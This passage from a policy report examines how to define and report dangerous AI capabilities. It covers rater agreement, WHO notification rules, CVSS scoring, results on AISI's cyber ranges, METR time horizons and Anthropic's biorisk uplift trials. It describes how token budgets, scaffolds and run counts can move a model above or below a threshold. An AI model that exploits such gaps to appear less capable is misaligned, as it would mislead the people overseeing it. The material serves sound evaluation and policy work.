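The exercise revealed places where the rules break down, but it can't show how often independent assessors would agree, because the people who designed the procedure also chose and classified the incidents. They acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgement calls. Ten cases, most of them already prominent, also can't provide a rate of misses or false alarms.

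### Agreement between people who classify AI incidents

A few studies have measured agreement between independent raters, usually to check a classification scheme that the researchers wanted to use for something else. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving AI and children. Two coders independently classified a random sample of 150, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They describe agreement as acceptable for the category of harm, but only moderate for how the system failed and for whether to flag a case as among the worst. Flagging the worst cases is the closest of these three judgements to deciding whether something is dangerous enough to report.

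Raters can agree much more often when they have a detailed rulebook and a narrower question. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 failures in services that run AI models by root cause, such as a fault in the infrastructure or a badly configured model. Two raters tried out a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled all the cases. When the researchers had 31 cases relabelled, the new labels matched the old ones about 90 per cent of the time (kappa 0.89). However, engineers can often trace the cause of an outage in the system's records, and raters have no such records to consult when judging whether a model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe.

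*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an engineer at Meta assigned each of 20 AI evaluation failures to the same class, even though the engineer had seen only the definitions and descriptions of the incidents. The result is encouraging, particularly because the engineer considered some of the cases ambiguous, but the sample is small. Two raters with a true agreement rate of 86 per cent would still agree on all 20 cases about one time in 20.

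Raters' backgrounds may also affect how well they agree. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers tagged five AI security incidents. Their average overlap was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number of different tags they use in total. They disagreed most about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders on the same kind of task was only about 0.55, but current models may do better than the 2024 model they tested.

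None of these figures can serve as an estimate of how often two reporters would agree about a dangerous capability. The samples are mostly small, and the raters often helped write the scheme. The raters in all four studies were also classifying past events, whereas a reporter deciding about Tern has to judge what could happen.

### Health officials and the two-of-four rule

The WHO's International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, are a much better test because hundreds of officials have to apply the same short definition. Until the current version took effect in June 2007, countries had to notify the WHO of particular diseases. They now have to report any event that might become an international emergency, including chemical and nuclear events, a change that *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* describes as a major innovation.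 In the terms used for AI laws, the WHO replaced a closed list with an open definition.

It kept a short list for the clearest cases. A country must notify the WHO of a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
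- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify. Officials must always work through the questions for certain diseases, such as cholera and Ebola. The Council of the EU's text of the 2024 amendments adds a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. Each country has a national focal point, an office that must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, according to *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*. Because the 24 hours start at the assessment rather than the outbreak, a slow assessment delays the report.

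*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) tested how consistently these offices apply the rule. The researchers sent ten short fictional scenarios to 193 focal points and received answers from 142. Respondents answered the four questions and then decided whether the country should notify the WHO. Seven experts answered separately, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of them gave it.

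For the median scenario, 78 per cent of focal points gave the most common answer, so two chosen at random would agree only about 66 per cent of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). On six scenarios, between 76 and 91 per cent agreed that the country should notify. On the other four, the majority was only 54 to 60 per cent, so two focal points chosen at random would agree about 50 to 52 per cent of the time.

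They were better at recognising events that required notification than at clearing those that did not. The typical focal point correctly identified four of the five events that the experts would have notified, but cleared only two of the four that the experts would not have. (The experts could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.)

Focal points did not fully agree even about wild polio, which is on the regulations' list of diseases that always require notification. No event in the study had more than 91 per cent support for notification, so at least 9 per cent of focal points did not support notifying the polio case. The survey may have encouraged this mistake by making respondents go through all four questions for polio as well, and a real case would probably get more attention than a short scenario, but a list can help only if reporters remember that it exists.

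About 64 per cent of focal points also broke the two-of-four rule at least once, affecting 15 per cent of all assessments. They answered yes to at least two questions in 71 per cent of assessments but concluded that the country should notify in only 66 per cent. Following the rule strictly would have made their conclusions worse by the experts' standard. The typical focal point would have cleared one of the four harmless events instead of two, with no significant improvement in catching the others. Some officials apparently sensed that their literal answers led to the wrong result and overrode them. Doing so probably improved accuracy here, but it also means that the written rule does not fully explain what gets reported.

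*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested accuracy on a much larger set of 175 historical outbreaks and other disease events. One investigator applied the four questions to each event, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The rule flagged 44 of the 46 events they identified, a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, so its specificity was only 38 per cent. A rule that requires two signs can therefore still produce many false alarms if each sign is easy to find, as "serious" and "unusual" are among emerging diseases.

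The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgement on 96 per cent of events for travel and trade restrictions and 81 per cent for international spread, but only 58 per cent for unusualness and 50 per cent for seriousness. Edelstein and colleagues recommend tightening the last two questions. Haustein and colleagues found that focal points were most often divided about the risk of international spread. The first study measured agreement with a later judgement, while the second measured agreement among officials. A drafter who wants both accuracy and consistency might need to rewrite the questions on unusualness, seriousness and international spread.

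Both groups of researchers accept many false alarms because a missed epidemic could do so much harm and because countries make few notifications under the rule. That reasoning would apply to AI only while the number of flags stays small. Real reports, unlike survey answers, are also subject to political pressure. Focal points readily chose to notify in the survey, but a WHO audit cited by Haustein and colleagues found that they were not yet a major source of early information. AI developers face similar commercial pressures.

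### Severity scores for software flaws

Drafters could replace a general judgement with a formula to try to avoid such disagreements. Security specialists use one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate software flaws. An evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as how an attacker reaches it and whether a user has to do anything. The formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity level from None to Critical. The same answers always produce the same score, so any disagreement about the score has to come from the answers.

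Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each score four flaws from a set of eight. They focused on three questions that experienced evaluators had described as difficult. One flaw in Adobe Acrobat allowed an attacker to run code when the victim opened a malicious document. About 60 per cent of respondents classified the attack as local, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. About 40 per cent classified it as a network attack, because the document usually arrives over the internet. The official guidance supports classifying it as local.

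Another flaw let an attacker store malicious code on a website, where it would run in the browser of anyone who visited. The official examples count visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58 per cent of respondents agreed. When the victim had to click on a specially made link, 76 per cent counted that as user interaction. Respondents also split about 60 to 40 on "scope", which is whether a flaw affects resources beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". With a 60 to 40 split, two respondents would agree 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

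When 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent gave at least one a different severity. The severity changed in 51 of the 118 repeated scores (43 per cent), although neither the flaws nor the written rules had changed. Similarly, if a developer's safety team reached different conclusions about Tern in spring and autumn, an outsider should not assume that the model or the evidence had changed.

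Two of the eight items provide some evidence about exclusions. Both were weaknesses that make other attacks easier but cause no damage alone: a server that reveals which version of its software it runs, and a missing protection for browser cookies. CVSS guidance assigns a severity of None when no damage occurs, which works much like an exclusion, but only 9 per cent of respondents rated the first weakness None and only 7 per cent the second. Public databases do assign scores to such weaknesses, so many respondents may have been following common practice. Others adjusted the inputs to get the result they wanted, including one who reported arbitrarily choosing a physical attack so that the formula would produce a low score. A developer could do the same with a formula for AI capabilities, perhaps without much conscious dishonesty.

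Years of experience with CVSS did not predict more correct answers, but using the official documents during scoring did. About 30 per cent of respondents had never read those documents. Wunder and colleagues suspect unclear questions and scattered guidance matter more than the personal characteristics they measured, which explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in correctness. In the WHO study, national income and frequency of use explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how closely focal points' answers matched the experts'. Neither result proves that wording is the main cause of inconsistency, but both suggest that hiring experienced reporters would not be enough to fix it.

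The study probably overstates disagreement about CVSS as a whole because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and the participants were volunteers. However, questions about a known software flaw should be easier to answer than questions about what an AI model might enable. About three-quarters of respondents considered CVSS useful, despite their complaints.

### A comparison these studies do not make

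These studies show that people often disagree about vague terms and sometimes ignore the rule for combining their answers. None of them randomly assigned reporters to either an any-indicator definition of a dangerous AI capability or one with exclusions, so they do not show which kind would produce more consistent reports. The advantage that the plain any-indicator rule had for dangerous and borderline models is therefore still supported only by arithmetic.

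Focal points in the WHO survey answered each of the four questions separately, so researchers with the individual answers could calculate how often the focal points would have agreed if the rule had required only one yes, or all four. A one-yes rule could not have cleared more of the harmless events than the two-of-four rule did when applied strictly. But this calculation would assume that people answer the questions the same way whatever the rule. Officials who know that a single yes will trigger a notification may become more reluctant to answer yes, just as some of them overrode the existing rule.

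A trial with AI evaluators would avoid that assumption. Researchers could give every evaluator the same files on 30 models, including some whose correct classification is known. Half of the evaluators, chosen at random, would get a list of sufficient indicators, and the other half would get the same list with an availability exclusion. The researchers would need to record which indicators each evaluator accepted as well as the final flag.

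## Drawing a line on a graded capability

Evaluators who accept the same indicators still have to decide how much of each is enough. Tern scored 71 per cent on the virology test. Its developer could draw the line at the virologists' average of 54 per cent, but a model doesn't change in any particular way at that score. Most dangerous capabilities are graded like this, with no natural point at which they begin. A model may break into a network on one attempt in a hundred, a later one on one in ten, and a still later one nearly always. Uplift can be 2 percentage points or 60, and the longest task a model can finish may take a person minutes or days.

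A drafter may find that some abilities begin at a natural point, but cannot count on it. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones had, often with a sharp jump in between. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement on the parts looks like sudden improvement on the whole. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, even with partial credit, models do no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text reaches a certain level.

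### The 32-step corporate network

The best-documented public example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has around 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model starts without login credentials and has to find flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI built the network because its earlier exercises tested one skill at a time, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps. But the network is small and undefended, and the attacker already has a foothold in it.

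Anterola and colleagues, who compared the companies' cyber thresholds, also collected the results on this network. The last column below adds the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent interval, a range of true completion rates compatible with each count.

| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
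| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

A reporter tracking the average number of steps completed would have seen Claude Opus 4.6 get halfway in February, but tracking only full completions would have shown nothing until April, and then a jump. Some of that jump probably comes from the scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. If a model succeeded at each step independently 90 per cent of the time, it would complete all 32 steps in only 3 per cent of runs (0.9³²). At 95 per cent per step it would complete 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent, 52 per cent. Real steps are not independent, since a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones, but a small gain in skill can still greatly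 increase completions.

Careful reports can give different counts for the same model, depending on when AISI ran the test and which version of the model it used. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change, and 6 for Mythos Preview, because AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development). The average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview probably belongs to the older checkpoint. If six runs had completed all 32 steps, the other four would have averaged only 7, fewer than much weaker models.

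### Budget, tools and the tester's skill

A score describes a model with a particular budget and tools. Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The results in the table are for 100 million tokens per run. According to Anterola and colleagues, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off. A model with no completions at 100 million tokens might therefore have some at a billion.

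A criminal group could easily afford such a budget. In a later test, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300.

If a threshold does not specify the testing budget, a developer can keep a model below it by ending runs early, and an outside evaluator can push the same model over it by using a larger budget, with both reporting truthfully. Anterola and colleagues therefore make the budget and the testing software part of the threshold.

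A fixed token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI also tests models on a set of shorter cyber tasks, capped at 2.5 million tokens each so that results can be compared over time. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it always solved all six. Whether GPT-5.5 can reliably do the sixth task therefore depends on the cap as well as the model.

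A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. AISI uses a simple scaffold, which it acknowledges lowers scores. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chooses a scaffold for each model, adjusts it on practice tasks and checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens. This probably brings out more of each model's ability, but the result then depends partly on how well METR's staff adjust the scaffold.

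Scores on CyberGym, a test in which models try to trigger known flaws in real software, can differ widely between set-ups. The best published score on all 1,507 tasks was about 20 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on a subset with OpenAI's own testing software. Part of the gap must be due to a better model, but the two figures aren't enough to work out how much.

A developer could reasonably run one test with a fixed budget and scaffold, to compare models, and another with the best tools and the largest budget a serious attacker might use. A definition could use either test, provided it specified which.

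### A ladder of thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose several thresholds instead of one. These rise from assisted multi-step attacks, through finding vulnerabilities autonomously, to autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A model reaches the lowest threshold when its completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. The test uses 100 million tokens, fixed testing software and a number of runs chosen in advance.

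They chose zero because no model released before 2026 had completed the network, and because they would have had to justify any other figure, such as 5 per cent. A practical argument for a low line is that attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, although in a real network failed attempts might alert somebody.

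The tests do not match the rungs perfectly. The lowest rung is supposed to represent assisted attacks, but the models get no human assistance on The Last Ones. A model that could complete the attack only with occasional advice from a person would not reach even that rung. The evidence for the middle rung comes from systems of several agents. One of them, TitanCA, found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. Anterola and colleagues count this as reaching the middle rung for such software, but the developer of a model inside such a system could reasonably question whether the ability belongs to the model or to the system.

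### One lucky run

In practice, the rule used by Anterola and colleagues flags any model that completes the network once, even though they use the lower bound to prevent one noisy result from deciding the classification. The bound is the true completion rate at which a tester would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least as many completions as were observed. If the true rate were zero, no completions would be possible, so a single completion always puts the bound above zero. For one completion in ten runs, solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives a bound of p = 0.25 per cent.

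That rule is defensible because one genuine completion proves that the rate is above zero. But the result then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of at least one completion in 10 runs and an 87 per cent chance in 100. Choosing the number in advance prevents a tester from continuing until a model succeeds, or stopping before it does. Two testers could still choose different numbers, so a shared threshold would have to specify one.

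A stricter rule could require the lower bound to exceed 5 per cent. With ten runs, that takes three completions, because the bound is 2.5 per cent after two and 6.7 per cent after three. GPT-5.5 would have been below the line on AISI's first count and above it on the second. The any-completion rule flags it both times, which favours the simpler rule. The main remaining danger is a false success, caused by a fault in the network or a solution that leaked into the training data. A tester can look for one by reading the log of the successful run.

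Showing that a model's capability is below a threshold is much harder than showing that it is above it. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5 per cent, but ten failures do not establish that. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail ten times in a row 60 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 20 per cent would do so 11 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 failures in a row, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. At the price of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, 59 runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $14,000, which a frontier developer can afford.

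Small counts are also a poor basis for ranking models. If Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were equally able, and two of their combined 20 runs succeeded, GPT-5.5 would have both successes by chance 24 per cent of the time. The evidence that these two models really differ comes more from the average number of steps. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is much harder to attribute to luck. If those two were equally able, and six of their combined 20 runs succeeded, Mythos Preview would have all six successes only about once in 185 times.

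### A harder network

Seven months after the first completions of The Last Ones, AISI published results on a much harder network, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never solved it.

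From these counts, the lower bound on the success rate on this network is 74 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra it is 72 per cent, or 62 per cent if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

It is less clear whether the two models have reached the top rung, because that rung requires a hardened target. Lind could argue that the network was hardened by pointing to its encrypted or signed internal traffic, the automated protection on each machine and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre's help in reviewing the design. Okoro could reply, using AISI's caveats as Help Net Security lists them, that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, that AISI had switched off an important Windows password protection, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Further runs on the same network would narrow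 the interval but would not settle this disagreement.

Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### Time horizons

Completion rates apply to one network. METR uses a more general scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

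*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons double every d months, the leading models will reach a threshold k times as high about d × log₂k months later, so developers that disagree about where to draw the line will report at different times. At 3.6 months per doubling, a developer that drew its line at 32 hours would raise a flag about seven months after one that drew it at 8 hours (3.6 × log₂4 = 7.2).

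Seven months matters because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only four to six months behind the leading ones, according to Haigh, who cites AISI. By the time the second developer flagged a model, people might already be able to download one as capable as the first model flagged.

The required success rate can matter more than the task length. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success rate of 50 per cent or much less may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but an attacker who gets only one chance needs more than 80 per cent.

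Measurements of long horizons are also very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. One reason is that, as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but the horizons were less robust. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

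The table converts these factors into months of progress, at one doubling every 3.6 months.

| Choice or source of error | Factor | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 32 hours, not 8 | 4 | 7 months |
| 80 per cent success required, not 50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 10.7 | 12 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 either way | 4 months either way |
| Width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 months |

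We know with more confidence how fast AI capabilities are improving than how capable any one model is. This is a problem for reporting, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends on how capable it is.

The conversion is only approximate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time also varies with the subject and the date of the estimate. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models exceeded both trends. A factor of four would mean a delay of 16 months on the first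 estimate and about 9 on the second.

### Several abilities, one score

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. In its November results, public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance also varies widely within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

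Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data of this kind, that models' horizons are far shorter on real work than on test tasks, and that the gap is growing. If so, a threshold for automated research that relied on METR's horizon would flag models too early. It could still be a useful warning, but it would poorly describe what the models can do inside a company.

In cybersecurity, the ranking of two models can depend on the test. Axios reports that GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on a set of capture-the-flag tasks but completed The Last Ones less often. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, with a less clear advantage at finding vulnerabilities. They propose tracking the two abilities separately.

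An average would hide such differences. Suppose that one model finds a usable flaw 90 per cent of the time and can exploit it 10 per cent of the time, while another does each 50 per cent of the time. Both average 50 per cent. But an attack needs both steps, so the first model succeeds in 9 per cent of attempts (0.9 × 0.1) and the second in 25 per cent. The first model would be more dangerous if its user already knew how to write exploits, so no single number can rank the two models both for that user and for one who relies on the model for both steps.

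Grading the tasks by difficulty does not solve the problem either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on challenges labelled Hard (17 per cent success) than on those labelled Easy (14 per cent), while Astra did much better on the Easy ones (63 per cent, compared with 39 per cent on Hard).

### A sharp line or a meaningful one

The lowest rung is clear enough that two reporters with the same logs would nearly always agree on whether a model had completed The Last Ones. But breaking into a small, undefended network is a long way from causing severe harm. This rung also becomes outdated quickly, because any model that solves Zero Energy every time can presumably complete The Last Ones. A developer could also train a model on similar networks, or avoid doing so, to influence whether it reaches the rung.

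A more meaningful line would be based on the harm itself. Anterola and colleagues estimate this harm by multiplying the yearly number of attacks of each type by their chance of success and the damage each success does, then subtracting the damage expected without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under assumptions they call illustrative, keeping the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would create. That implies public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, or between $13 billion and $133 billion across the interval of the starting estimate.

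Vagueness makes reporting less consistent mainly when a model is near the line. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, but every figure in that range is well above $1 billion, so reporters who disagreed about the figure would still agree on the flag. When access is limited to vetted customers, whether the same method leads to a flag depends on the assumptions.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research now poses this difficulty. One way to cross it is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation. METR's researchers studied the company from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded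 that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. A reporter who wanted to be confident of a full doubling could disagree, because the interval includes values well below 2. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

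Whether to use a sharp line or a judgement about harm depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two thresholds that companies typically use. They use one to identify abilities that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards, and the other to decide whether a model with safeguards is acceptable to train further or release. A sharp line suits the first purpose, since a false alarm leads mostly to more testing and protection, and regulators need to compare companies. Deciding whether to release a model calls for a judgement about harm, even if people will make it less consistently.

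Drafters can also make a sharp line less arbitrary by working backwards from the ability they fear. Suppose they consider a horizon of 40 hours dangerous and safeguards take six months to build. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months (2^(6/3.6)). Allowing for a 2.3-fold measurement error too, they should draw the line about 7.3 times lower, at five and a half hours. Any dispute about the line would then be about relevant facts: which horizon is dangerous, how long safeguards take to build, how fast horizons double and how large the measurement error is.

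Any line will need replacing as models improve. A framework could keep the description of the dangerous capability in its main text and put the test, token budget, number of runs and pass mark in an annex, with a date for the next revision. Testers should run a few older models on each new test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, so readers can tell whether a new flag means the model is better or the line is lower.

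## What to report when tests cannot settle the question

A threshold is useful only if a test can show whether a model has crossed it. For biological weapons, developers have to rely on written tests or harmless substitute tasks. A strong model can pass all the ones that are easy to run, and its developer may still be unsure whether the model would help a novice make a weapon.

### Ruling out and ruling in

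Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test covers something that any dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that does badly on it probably lacks the capability. A rule-in test is hard enough that success is good evidence of the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, since rule-in tests usually require trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

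Rule-out tests stop working as models improve. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and dangerous models pass a written test 99 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10 to 69 per cent. If 80 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 12 per cent. A failure would still be strong evidence that a model is harmless, but strong models no longer fail. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models clearly outscore human experts on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, whereas in early 2023 they mostly scored lower.

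Trials with people can also leave the question open. If a trial gives a range for a model's uplift, the capability is ruled in when the whole range is above the threshold and ruled out when the whole range is below it. When the threshold falls inside the range, the label depends on who has the burden of proof. A reporter who must flag a model unless the capability is ruled out will flag it, while one who may flag it only if the capability is ruled in will not.

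### The precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that a model also needed these safeguards if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below that threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted to show that a model did not need them.

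Anthropic's most direct evidence was a planning trial. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

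| Test | Line set in advance | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |

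Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company concluded that it was too close to that level to rule the capability out. The trial's small size supports that caution. The card gives a spread of 13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.75 to 3.6 times, which includes 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.15 to 2.5 times, which is entirely below 2.8.

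However, the trial could not have ruled the capability in. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and the threshold for significant added risk was five times. Anthropic also offered an alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the trial could not have met it either, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

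Sonnet 4's test results were less clear than its classification suggests. It scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic cleared the model after considering the planning trial and the opinion of Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. That was a reasonable judgement, but a stricter reporter could have declined to clear either model.

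Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers (programs that block dangerous material in the model's inputs and outputs) and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. It called the decision precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that a laboratory study Anthropic ran in 2024 found no uplift. But the study had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well on its basic tasks. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

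*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used the internet alone, and the other also used the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

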